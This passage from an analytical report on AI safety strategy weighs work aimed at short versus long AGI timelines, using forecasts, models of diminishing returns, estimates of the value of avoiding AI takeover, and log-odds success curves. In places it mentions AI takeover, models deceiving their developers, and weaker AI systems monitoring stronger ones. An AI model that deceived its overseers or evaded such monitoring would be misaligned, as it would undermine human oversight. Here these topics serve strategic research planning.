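| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spread evenly | 8% | 0.09 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
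| Ord | 20% | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Kokotajlo | At least 50% | At least 1 | At least 15 | At least 3 |
| Legg | At least 65% | At least 1.9 | At least 28 | At least 5.6 |

The last two columns give the value of soon work divided by the value of later work, so a figure above 1 favours soon work. In the fixed-work model, soon work is worth more on every forecast, though only slightly more on the experts'. In the growth model, it is worth more only for people who give early AI at least a 25% chance. Someone who shares Ord's timelines therefore has to decide how much future work her present work will bring in.

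Recent forecasting errors are a reason to give the experts' row somewhat less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But people can be wrong about 18 months of progress and still be right about when AGI will arrive, especially under a definition as demanding as the institute's.

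The other parameters come from 2015 and from a twenty-year definition of "soon", and they may no longer hold. One of them is r(L)/r(S), the ratio of total work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10% to 25% a year. If total safety work grows at these rates, there will be 3 to 15 times as much in 15 years as in three. At the low end, with the other 2015 medians unchanged, the "soon" scenario has to be at least about a fifth as likely as the "later" one for work on it to be worth more, a threshold that Ord's forecast only just meets. At the high end, it has to be only 1/22 as likely.

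The ratio of past work, h(L)/h(S), may even have reversed. In 2015 the institute's researchers thought people had done about three times as much work on the later problem. Since then, much of the field has turned to existing language models, which are more relevant to an early deadline. Ord also sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He thinks people outside the field do too little to prepare for early AI, but suspects that the field may have gone from hedging against early AI to betting on it. If twice as much past work now suits the soon problem, the growth model requires soon to be twice as likely as later, a probability of two thirds, which is far above Ord's forecast.

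The risk of finishing too late is often a smaller consideration. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He also says that how neglected AI safety is now can matter more than the risk of being late. The fixed-work model supports this, since a tenfold difference in total work matters far more than a 20% loss.

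### Whether the returns are really logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt used a log-uniform distribution of difficulty as a convenient approximation to a smooth curve. In his illustration, it was rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. In a later essay, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he suggested checking what happens with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

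Suppose the curve is centred on 10,000 researcher-years, with about a two-thirds chance that *D* lies between 300 and 300,000. An extra researcher-year is then worth eight times as much at a total of 1,000 as at 10,000, instead of ten times. It is worth only about five times as much at 100 as at 1,000. The advantage of early deadlines shrinks when the early total is very small, because the field is probably too far from a solution for one more researcher-year to matter.

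A known minimum amount of work would weaken the argument more. Cotton-Barratt considers a project that needs 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work in addition to a part of unknown difficulty. If AI arrives after only 900 researcher-years, the project has failed and an extra year of work achieves nothing, though that year might still help if AI arrives later. The long, indivisible lines of research that Soares describes would have a similar effect, because they take a minimum amount of calendar time.

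Evidence from the history of science supports diminishing returns, but it is less clear that the returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt's survey of the evidence cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has followed a similar pattern, although other causes may contribute. Roland Wagner-Döbler, however, found logarithmic returns only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

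AI safety is a young field, so square-root returns are worth trying in the model. The value of an extra year of work is then inversely proportional to the square root of the total work, so a tenfold difference in the total makes early work only 3.2 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 result drops from 3.3 to 1.0, making the two kinds of work equally good. The break-even rises from 1/15 to about 1/5. In the growth model, square-root returns favour the later problem more strongly, because the extra work grows faster than its value per hour falls. S-shaped success curves can change the comparison again.

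### Work that helps at both deadlines

Both models treat *S* and *L* as separate problems. Cotton-Barratt thought this unrealistic in the growth model, but didn't know which way it would shift the answer. A simple extension shows what it depends on. Let *R* be the value of soon work relative to later work, as in the table. Suppose that if AI arrives late, soon work turns out to be worth a fraction *s* of what later work would have achieved. Suppose also that if AI arrives soon, later work achieves a fraction *t* of what soon work would have. In units of v(L), soon work is then worth R + s and later work 1 + tR, so soon work wins if

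R ≥ (1 − s) / (1 − t)

If *s* and *t* are equal, the break-even stays where it was, but it falls if soon work carries over better than later work. If *s* is 0.5 and *t* is 0.1, for example, *R* only has to reach 0.56. Ord's forecast would then favour soon work even in the growth model with the 2015 medians.

There is a good case that work aimed at short timelines carries over better to long timelines than the reverse. Forethought points out that such work builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. A programme that introduces school pupils to the field, by contrast, will have achieved little if AI arrives in three years. But Forethought also warns that people can't always postpone work aimed at long timelines without losing something.

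Current research may not carry over if AI changes. In the Cybernews poll reported by Playtech, 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Ord notes that nine years before he wrote *Broad Timelines*, there were no large language models. By 2035, different companies could be leading, different governments could be in power, and China could be ahead in computer chips. A study of how a current model deceives its users might then be worth little, though the researcher who did it would still have most of her skills.

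Some early work could make a late deadline harder to meet, which would make *s* negative. For example, a safety group that compromises its values to win over the people who now run AI companies and governments may regret it when others replace them. Ord recommends that anyone who takes long timelines seriously compromise less in this way.

### When an early date passes

Cotton-Barratt expected fear of embarrassment to keep people from preparing for AI that arrives early. If early AI has a 1% chance, someone who prepares for it has a 99% chance of looking foolish, and it is hard to ask her to spend twenty years on work that will probably seem a waste. He also worried that if this work became too prominent and too confident and AI did not arrive early, people might be less willing to listen to warnings about later AI.

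Some evidence supports the fear of embarrassment. Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found in *Crying wolf* that people hesitate to warn about unlikely, large-scale risks because they expect to be called alarmist and blamed for wasted resources if nothing happens. AI researchers who took part worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely but smaller one. But the situations were mostly imagined, and the studies don't show how much support a real field would lose.

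Even a small loss could matter, because AI is more likely to arrive late than early on timelines such as Ord's. In the earlier example, there is a 20% chance that AI arrives after 1,000 researcher-years and an 80% chance that it arrives after 10,000. An alarming campaign about early AI that attracts another 100 researcher-years before the early deadline would add about one percentage point to the chance of success if AI is early, or 0.2 points overall. If the early date then passes without AI and the field loses 2.4% of its later effort, about 240 researcher-years, this cancels the gain. If it loses 10%, the damage is more than four times the gain.

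Ord expects some loss of credibility in 2027, because many people heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, though it was meant as an illustrative scenario. He thinks the public treats a named year as the point when it can start complaining that nothing has happened. Even forecasters who are right about the trend may face such complaints. Todd says people usually criticize AI as overhyped, even though most forecasts over the 18 months he examined were too slow.

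Working on early deadlines in 2015 still looks defensible. The institute's median ratio implied only an 18% chance of AI by 2035, assuming it was certain to arrive by 2085. Forecasters on Metaculus now expect the first general AI system by late 2030. An early bet can therefore look better with time, even if some of its dates were wrong.

Stating probabilities instead of dates may limit the damage. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports on research by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, who found that people are more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that include a probability. Participants in Caviola and colleagues' study were also more forgiving of someone whose warning proved wrong if that person had said how likely the risk was. The benefit may be smaller for people who forecast AGI, because they can't build a record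 over hundreds of warnings as weather forecasters can. Still, a safety group can spend all its time preparing for early deadlines while telling the public that it gives them only a 20% chance.

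## Comparing short, medium and long timelines

The calculations so far have treated success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. But a world that avoids an AI catastrophe in 2027 may turn out better or worse than one that avoids it in 2045, which changes how much good it does to prevent the catastrophe. A January 2026 note on leverage by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes this into account and compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. It leaves open how likely each date is, so it concerns Δ(t) and V(t) in the basic formula, not p(t). In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney thinks people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they can have more impact in.

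If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably have done it. Governments and most industries outside software will have adopted little AI, and there will be no binding international agreements on it. By 2035, the leader is still probably American, but it could be a government project or a company that has overtaken today's leaders, and there is a substantial chance that it is Chinese. People will have had a decade to get used to AI at the level of early 2026 or better. Forethought considers the United States and China about equally likely to lead by 2045.

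### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Forethought measures the future on a scale from 0, for a future in which AI has taken over, to 1, for the best future that people could achieve. The expected value of the future is then the chance of avoiding takeover multiplied by the average value of a future without takeover. People can improve it in two ways:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

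trajectory impact = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

Research on whether a model deceives its developers aims at takeover impact. Work to stop a small group from using AI to stage a coup aims at trajectory impact, because a coup could spoil the future even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want.

Suppose the takeover risk is 30% and a future without takeover is worth 0.27 on average. The expected value is 0.7 × 0.27, or 0.189. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 0.0027, while raising the value of a future without takeover from 0.27 to 0.28 adds 0.007. A project that did both would add 0.0098, which is 0.0001 more than the sum, because the higher value would also apply to the futures in which the project prevented takeover. Forethought counts this extra 0.0001 as trajectory impact.

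In this example, improving a future without takeover by a hundredth of the scale is worth 2.6 times as much as reducing takeover risk by one percentage point. If that future's value were only 0.068, the improvement would be worth ten times as much as the reduction. People who expect the future to fall far short of its potential therefore have a reason to work on improving its trajectory, but only if that isn't much harder than reducing takeover risk. The note contains no estimate of how hard it is.

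### What a later date changes

Forethought expects *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, to be slower if it starts later. AI can speed up its own progress by improving its software, designing better chips, or helping to produce more of them. Software improves fastest and will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff would come mostly from better software, while a later one may have to wait for factories to make new chips. More generally, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly after that.

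A slow takeoff gives governments more warning and time to respond. Forethought thinks this helps most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming, such as pandemics and wars between great powers. It helps somewhat less with the concentration of power, and least with changes to people's values that they would reject on reflection. A later date also allows eight to eighteen more years of progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions. By then, AI of today's kind will have spread through society. It could improve government decisions and defences against disease, but it could also help people produce propaganda and biological weapons. Forethought weakly expects the benefits to be larger than the harms.

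Superintelligence arriving later might make the future worse for two main reasons. First, China would probably have more influence. Second, the years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, because AI could already help someone engineer a pandemic but nobody would yet have the defences that more advanced AI could provide. If that danger were 0.5% a year, waiting from 2027 to 2045 would add a risk of almost 9%.

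The date also affects how far extra work can reduce takeover risk. At the 10% to 25% annual growth that Forethought reports for the effective altruism community, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and about six to 56 times as large in 2045. But the community could die out, lose its money or drift away from its values. Even if it doesn't, governments and other funders will probably be working on the problem too by then, so there may be fewer good opportunities left.

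Forethought thinks AI takeover is less likely if timelines are longer. More people will have worked on preventing it, and a slower takeoff makes it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. This works less well when a new system is far more capable than the one checking it. The best counterargument is that current AI may be an unusually safe kind, and if AI research is automated soon, systems like today's will probably do it. Language models learn from human writing and understand human values well, whereas a system that learned from scratch to win strategy games would not. That understanding may make it fairly easy to train language models to act on human values.

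A later date has another disadvantage for trajectory work, because safety researchers may have less influence by then. Many of them now work at or with the leading AI companies. They would find it harder to reach the people in charge of a government project, and harder still if that project were Chinese. But people have only recently begun to analyse some of the relevant dangers in depth, including AI-enabled coups, and another decade of research might reveal much better ways to prevent them.

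### The estimate for each date

Two people, whom the note calls Mia and Will, estimated the value of a future without takeover at each date. They assumed that almost all of the expected value comes from "near-best" futures, and that people will probably miss such a future if any of several things goes wrong within about a century:

- Fewer than 20 people gain control of nearly all the world's resources.
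- A pandemic, war or other catastrophe causes extinction or does lasting damage to civilisation.
- Too few of the people with power have values that would lead them to a near-best future after good reflection.
- People fix their values too early or adopt corrupting ideas, or groups with different values fail to bargain with each other.

The table gives the chance of avoiding each failure, assuming people have avoided AI takeover and the failures in the rows above. Mia and Will also included the chance of reaching a near-best future if none of these things goes wrong, but they had no strong view on how it varies with the date and set it to 1 throughout.

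| Chance of avoiding | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Too few people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
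| Product of the four | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| Multiplier in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The note gives Mia's multiplier for 2045 as 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.157. This lowers her ratio of the value of a 2035 future to that of a 2045 one from 1.93 to 1.75. Will's ratio is 1.62 before rounding, compared with 1.58 in the note. A 2035 future is therefore worth 62% to 75% more than a 2045 one, not 58% to 93% more, so the corrected estimates agree more closely than the note's figures do. The order of the dates stays the same. Both sets of estimates put 2035 well ahead, and Will's values for 2027 and 2045 are almost equal.

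Mia's estimates give 2035 a 31% advantage over 2027, and Will's give it 56%. Forethought rounds this range to 30–50%. It attributes the lower value of a 2027 future mainly to the risk of extreme power concentration, but the row for that risk accounts for a difference of only 5% to 8%, while the rows on values and on reflection each account for 10% to 22%. The explanation may still be partly right for Mia's estimates, because one reason she gave 2027 a lower figure on values was that she thought milder concentrations of power, such as control by 100 people, were somewhat more likely on very short timelines.

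The values and reflection rows are also the ones readers have most reason to dispute. Will's figures there are so low partly because he gives some weight to the idea that only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies have good enough values. A less demanding reader might count any future as a success if it avoids takeover, dictatorship and catastrophe. Only the top two rows would matter to her, and by those rows 2035 is only 4% to 6% better than 2027 and 8% to 10% better than 2045. She could reasonably ignore the date when judging how much a saved future is worth.

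Mia and Will were unsure of the result. Mia called many of her numbers "illegible guesses", and both admitted that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The two dates would have tied if Mia had raised three of her estimates by two to four points for 2027 and lowered them by the same amounts for 2035. The note's more lasting contribution is its reminder to include the value of the future in the calculation.

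### The premise about China

Before making the estimate, Mia and Will thought a later date would probably bring a better future, because the short-timeline worlds seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds largely because China is more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, at a later date. Mia put the chance of this at 10% in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. Both guessed that if China gained such a lead, there would be about a 50% chance that fewer than 20 people would control almost everything. For the United States, Mia's figure fell from 22% in 2027 to 7% in 2045, and Will's ranged from 10% to 20%.

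In Mia's figures for 2045, China accounts for 25 percentage points of this risk (50% of 50%) and the United States for only about 2.5. The argument for the premise is that a few people already hold most of the power in an authoritarian state. Fewer people with different values would remain to bargain with each other, and bad ideas would be harder to criticize.

If a dominant China were no more prone to extreme concentration of power than a dominant United States at the same date, Mia's overall values would become about 0.22 for 2027, 0.31 for 2035 and 0.20 for 2045. The 2045 timeline would still come last, because of her low figures for values and reflection. If those figures also stayed at their 2035 levels, 2045 would be worth about 0.32, slightly more than 2035. Keeping them at those levels probably goes too far, because Mia had other reasons for lowering them, including a fear that AI-generated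 ideas might corrupt people's values on longer timelines.

This fear is also an argument against the premise. Mia suggested that a society might need state control over information to resist such ideas. In that case, a future dominated by China could do better than an open one. Will was particularly unsure about this part of the estimate.

It is also hard to know what either country will be like by 2045. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says the United States might no longer be an ally of Europe by the late 2030s. He also thinks the two countries could agree not to build superintelligence once AI systems are dangerous enough for leaders to fear for their own families and countries. A long timeline would give leaders more time to reach such an agreement. Mia and Will allowed for the possibility that nobody gains a decisive lead, but a treaty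 might improve the outlook for later dates by more than their figures reflect.

### Who should aim at which date

Since a 2035 future is worth 30% to 50% more than a 2027 one, someone working on takeover risk has more leverage on 2027 only if she can reduce the risk by 30% to 50% more there. For example, if she could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035, she would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. By the less demanding standard above, she would need a difference of only 4% to 6%.

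Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once plausibly meet this condition. They already know the current AI systems and the people who build them, and trained people are scarce if timelines are short. Funders, by contrast, would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. By 2035 their grants could have built new organisations, and if takeoff is slow, money might also pay for a lot of research by AI systems. Forethought therefore advises funders to focus on dates nearer 2035.

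The advice to researchers already needs some adjustment, because Forethought wrote it in January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. For the researcher in December 2026, it is one year away. She could test a model for a known problem in that time, but she could hardly finish a study, publish it and persuade several companies to change their training. The note's summary gives a broader range of two to ten years for takeover work, with direct work at the shorter end. Two years from late 2026 is around the end of 2028.

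Forethought tentatively suggests that people working to improve the long-run future should focus on dates such as 2045. Their work only matters if there is no takeover, and avoiding takeover is more likely at later dates. Suppose the chance of avoiding it is 60% in 2027 and 85% in 2045. If they can improve the future equally at both dates, their work is worth 42% more in 2045. 2027 would become the better target only if their influence over AI projects shrank enough by 2045 to cut the improvement they could achieve by about 30%. A particular person might well lose that much if she has closer contacts at today's companies than she could hope for in a later government project.

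None of this takes probability into account. Suppose a funder gives 2027 a 10% chance and 2035 a 40% chance. With Mia's values, a project that helps only in 2027 has to cut takeover risk 5.2 times as much as one that helps only in 2035 to be worth as much, because 2035 is four times as likely and its future is worth 1.31 times as much. She and other funders could easily disagree more about p(t) than about the value of the future.

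### Ord's case for a portfolio

Two months later, in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued that everyone's probability distribution over timelines should be roughly as broad as his own, which has an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Well-informed people from different fields still disagree about the date, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly everyone who disagrees is wrong.

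Even forecasters known for early dates are less certain than their medians suggest. In Kokotajlo's forecast, which Ord reproduces, 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord divides the same forecast by presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later ones. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have an almost two-thirds chance of being unprepared.

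Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years, 30% between then and 2038, and 50% later. Weighting Mia's values for 2027, 2035 and 2045 by these probabilities gives 0.042, 0.082 and 0.078. A project that helps only in the next five years would have to reduce takeover risk about twice as much as one that helps only in the middle period to be worth the same. The comparison is rough, because Ord forecasts transformative AI, which may come some time after AI research is fully automatic, and he gives a good deal of probability to dates long after 2045.

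He compares the situation to a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, while others expect it to take ten years or more. The mayor shouldn't assume the later date just because the experts disagree. She needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but if she prepares only that, she wastes years in which the town could have built earthworks to divert the lava. Waiting until the experts agree is no better, because by then there may be time only for the crudest responses.

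For AI, the equivalent of the earthworks includes books, new research fields, organisations and careers in government. In the interview, Ord adds international treaties, alternatives to current alignment methods, and institutions for a world with little work left for people. Some projects make sense only on a long timeline. He sees no point in starting a European alternative to the American AI companies if AI will transform the world in two years, but it could be the most important project of all if that takes ten years. Opportunities that look closed today may also open. For instance, mass unemployment could make slowing AI down a popular policy.

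Ord estimates that a project that takes five years to pay off may lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value because AI could arrive first. The project is still clearly worth starting if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of a quick one. If it would have only twice the impact, it keeps a clear advantage on Ord's own timelines, where it loses 20%, but not on Kokotajlo's, where it loses at least half. Few people can estimate the impact of a book or a new institution accurately enough to tell a twofold advantage from a tenfold one, though a hundredfold advantage would leave plenty of room for error.

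Ord agrees that work on short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and of preparing for the period when society is least ready. He recommends giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. But he thinks the field as a whole should decide how to spread its effort, and that each person can then specialise. Suppose one researcher can do 10 units of good on an early timeline or 2 on a late one, and another has the opposite strengths. If each specialises in what she does best, they do 10 units of good on each timeline, compared with 6 if each divides her time equally.

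Specialisation also makes sense because different kinds of work matter on different timelines. For example, Delaney says that policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, US government policy matters on almost all timelines, and Chinese domestic policy matters more on medium and long ones. Someone who has spent ten years learning how Chinese ministries work would probably waste that expertise by switching to a one-year project at an American company.

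A person who specialises in preparing for AI to arrive late may feel foolish if it arrives early. Ord replies that a bad outcome doesn't make the decision wrong, and that people shouldn't choose a plan just to minimise regret. He worries instead about everyone making the same bet and treating it as certain.

### Picking a single timeline

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* gives newcomers different advice. In mathematics, "argmax" means the option with the highest value, and the "~" means "roughly". The newcomer writes down her probabilities for AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and the plan she would follow for each date if she were certain of it. She estimates how much each plan would lower the risk, multiplies that by the probability of its date, and follows the plan with the highest result.

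The advice was a response to people who came to believe in short timelines, dropped their other work, and started on safety research that might produce results quickly. Many had little research experience, so they could achieve little in a short time. Someone who might do ten times as much good in 2042 after a PhD as in 2027 without one should probably do the PhD, unless she thinks a 2027 timeline is at least ten times as likely as a 2042 one.

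Read literally, the method can lead to the worst choice, as the invented options from the beginning of this report show. Studying a current model was worth 20 in 2029 and 4 in 2040, training newcomers was worth 8 and 10, and saving the money was worth 0 and 12. Suppose the researcher gives 2029 a 30% chance and 2040 a 70% chance. Her best plan for 2029 is to study the model, which scores 0.3 × 20, or 6. Her best plan for 2040 is to save, which scores 0.7 × 12, or 8.4. By this method she should save. But counting both dates, training is worth 9.4, studying 8.8 and saving 8.4, so she has picked the worst of the three. She never considered training because it isn't the best plan for either date.

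The post does suggest blending plans for different dates, but mainly for people who are averse to risk. In this example, training is the best choice even for someone who cares only about the expected result. She can avoid the mistake by estimating what each plan would achieve at each date and adding up the results. One reader suggested also comparing strategies that change over time, such as following the plan for the early date until 2027 and then switching if AGI hasn't arrived.

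The dates chosen can also affect the answer. Another reader, who thought AGI would most likely arrive within five years, objected that the exercise would mislead people with similar views and asked why it didn't use 2024, 2026 and 2028. The reply was that the original dates were a reasonable default based on opinion in the community, and that anyone could choose others. But when someone scores one date at a time, a date that stands for a long period gets more probability and so a higher score. Adding up each plan's results over all the dates largely removes this problem.

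Several replies concerned the estimates newcomers would enter. One reader thought people overestimate how long they need to become useful, since a few had contributed within their first year, though most of those had a background in machine learning or AI. The same reader expected the field to grow, and thought one researcher among 300 would be more useful than one among 1,500. A second reader had met many people who chose a PhD because they believed they could do nothing on a short timeline. This reader thought they had overlooked governance and outreach, and had forgotten that forecasts had repeatedly moved earlier. Both readers' arguments favour starting direct work sooner.

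The post also discusses what would happen if everyone followed its advice. One reply was that if everyone did a PhD, the field would produce less research in the meantime, and other machine-learning researchers would have less to engage with. A more general problem is that people with similar forecasts will tend to pick the same date. Suppose ten people already work on each of two dates, the later date is 70% likely, and returns are logarithmic. The first newcomer will do 2.3 times as much good on the later date as on the earlier one. But if 100 newcomers choose the later date, the next person will do 4.7 times as much good on the earlier one.

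The two kinds of advice are therefore more similar than they seem. If people take account of what others are doing when estimating their own impact, they will spread their work across the possible dates, as Ord wants. But nobody has a good count of how much work is aimed at each date, and Ord says it is hard to know the full portfolio. So a newcomer may do better to ask several people in the field which kinds of work they struggle to find people to do.

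A plan can also be valuable because it improves the estimates. One reader pointed out that a person who plans as if she were certain of a date has no reason to look for evidence about timelines, or about how well she would do at other work. Someone who thinks she would be a great researcher in ten years could test that with an internship before committing to a PhD. Another reader applied a mathematical rule of exploring for the first 37% of the available time and then committing. With 15 years left, that allows about five and a half years of exploring. But if the reader counted earlier work as a software engineer, along with recent study and research, four years of exploring had already passed and about three were left. If the computer science degree counted too, less than one was left.

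## How the estimated risk changes what extra work can achieve

A person's year of safety work may have little effect on the chance of success, Δ in the basic formula, when the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe is either very high or very low. If the risk is 90%, the problem is probably so hard, or the world so badly prepared, that her work is unlikely to change the outcome. If the risk is 1%, things will probably go well without her. Someone who estimates the risk at 90% therefore doesn't necessarily have more reason to work on safety than someone who estimates it at 10%, even though there is more risk to remove.

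### The success curve and log-odds

A *success curve* gives the probability of a good outcome for each total amount of safety effort made by the time that effort is needed. People often assume a logistic curve, an S-shape that is almost flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. The term appears in the title of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue from MIRI (Soares's institute) about building novel systems.

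A simple way to get this curve is to suppose that safety research has to reach a certain quality, and that nobody knows exactly how high the threshold is. Let *q* be the quality that researchers achieve, *m* the best guess of the threshold, and *s* a measure of how uncertain the guess is. If the uncertainty has the logistic form, a bell curve with slightly fat tails, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q − m)/s))

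The *log-odds* of success are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here they equal (q − m)/s, so each extra unit of quality adds 1/s to them, whatever the starting point. Two people who disagree about *m* can still agree on this step. To turn it into a probability, they need the slope of the curve, which is p(1 − p). Work that adds a small amount *k* to the log-odds therefore raises the chance of success by about

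k × p × (1 − p)

The table applies this to work that adds 0.1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.105.

| Risk of catastrophe | Log-odds of success | Gain by the rule, in percentage points | Exact gain | Share of the risk removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.60 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9.4% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 8.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.0% |
| 90% | −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.0% |
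| 99% | −4.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |

The same work achieves about 25 times as much at a risk of 50% as at 1% or 99%. The top three risks are close to the estimates from the Metaculus forecasters, the median AI researcher and the Harvard audience. The Harvard audience's estimate is five times the median researcher's, but by this rule the audience should expect only 2.8 times as much from the same work.

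The last column shows why describing a project's impact as a percentage of the risk can mislead. A project that removes 5% of a 50% risk lowers it by 2.5 percentage points, far more than the 0.1 points gained by removing 10% of a 1% risk.

The factor of 25 depends on the shape of the curve. It drops to about 15 with a normal distribution instead of a logistic one. With the log-uniform distribution used earlier to derive diminishing returns, the difference disappears, because each doubling of effort adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of solving the problem until success is certain. The rule is therefore a better guide to the general pattern than to exact ratios.

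### When people disagree about the risk

Alignment researchers have discussed how two people might react to the same discovery. Suppose someone finds a practical way to translate what an AI model knows into terms people understand, and it works so well that other hard problems start to look easier to solve. A person who put the risk at 20% might lower that estimate to 10%, while a person who put it at 99% might lower it only to 98%.

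In percentage points, the discovery is ten times as valuable to the optimist as to the pessimist. In log-odds, it raises the optimist's estimate of success by 0.81 (from 1.39 to 2.20) and the pessimist's by 0.70 (from −4.60 to −3.89). They nearly agree about how far the discovery goes towards solving the problem, and disagree mainly about how much else has to go right.

Log-odds therefore let people with very different risk estimates discuss a piece of research without first settling how likely humanity is to survive. They may still disagree about its effect. If the pessimist thinks the method will stop working on more capable models, she will give it a much smaller step than 0.70.

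A pessimist might also care about work that barely changes her estimate, for a reason that is easiest to see in log-odds. From a 1% chance of success, five successive steps of 1.0 in log-odds add 1.7, 4.3, 9.9, 18.7 and 24.4 percentage points. The first step leaves the chance below 3%, but the later, larger gains depend on it. When success is unlikely, people's contributions can therefore make each other more valuable. A pessimist might reasonably prefer a project to which she expects many others to contribute, even though neglectedness normally counts in a project's favour.

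She should still compare projects by how many percentage points they add to the chance of success, because what matters is whether the catastrophe happens. Adding 1.0 to the log-odds of success raises a 1% chance by 1.7 points, while adding only 0.2 raises a 50% chance by 5 points.

### What a 50% risk can mean

A single risk estimate doesn't determine how much extra work can achieve. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 50%. The first thinks the risk is 50% however the open questions about AI turn out. The second thinks alignment is either easy, with a 1% risk, or almost impossible, with a 99% risk, and finds these equally likely. For the first researcher, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so work that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success lowers the risk by about 2.5 percentage points. For the second, p(1 − p) is about 0.01 in either case, so the same work lowers the risk by about 0.1 points.

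In general, the average slope is

p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)

where p̄ is the average chance of success and Var(p) is the variance of that chance across the possible worlds. In the split case, the variance is 0.49², or 0.2401, which leaves 0.0099 of the original 0.25.

Survey answers don't show this difference. A respondent who says 10% might think the risk is 10% however hard the problem turns out to be, in which case the slope is 0.09. Or she might think there is a 10% chance that the problem is so hard that the risk is 99%, and a 90% chance that the risk is only 0.1%. Her average is still about 10%, but the slope is 0.0019, so extra work is worth almost fifty times less. A funder who wants to use the median from the AI Impacts survey would also have to ask how respondents arrived at their answers.

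When the odds in the two worlds differ this much, learning which world is real can be worth more than improving the odds in either. Suppose humanity could halt AI development, and a halt would give a 40% chance of a good outcome in both worlds because somebody might break it. Without further evidence, going ahead is better because it gives an average chance of 50%. If a test revealed which world was real, people could go ahead in the easy world and halt in the hard one, for an average of 69.5%. The test would add 19.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 from the ordinary research. A real test would be less reliable, and it would be worth nothing if the people in charge ignored it, but even a much weaker test could be worth more than the ordinary research.

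### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014), Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended aiming safety research at fast takeoffs. They expected that in a slow takeoff, concern about AI would spread through society and attract perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before, so an extra year of early research would matter less. In February 2017, a reader asked whether the recommendation depended on how likely success was in each case. If a fast takeoff is almost hopeless, it lies at the flat bottom of the success curve, where extra work might achieve very little.

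According to the reply, this should change the allocation only modestly. None of the arguments about the problem's difficulty seemed very robust, so people should give some probability to a broad range of difficulties. The reply accepted that the S-shaped curve is plausible if the horizontal axis is the logarithm of effort. In that case, extra work probably has more effect towards the left of the curve than in the middle.

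The answer looks inconsistent with the p(1 − p) rule, but a step along a logarithmic axis takes more work the further right it starts. Suppose the log-odds of success are b × ln(x/D), where *x* is the total number of researcher-years, *D* is the number that gives an even chance, and *b* is larger if people know the difficulty more precisely. The value of one more researcher-year is then

b × p(1 − p) / x

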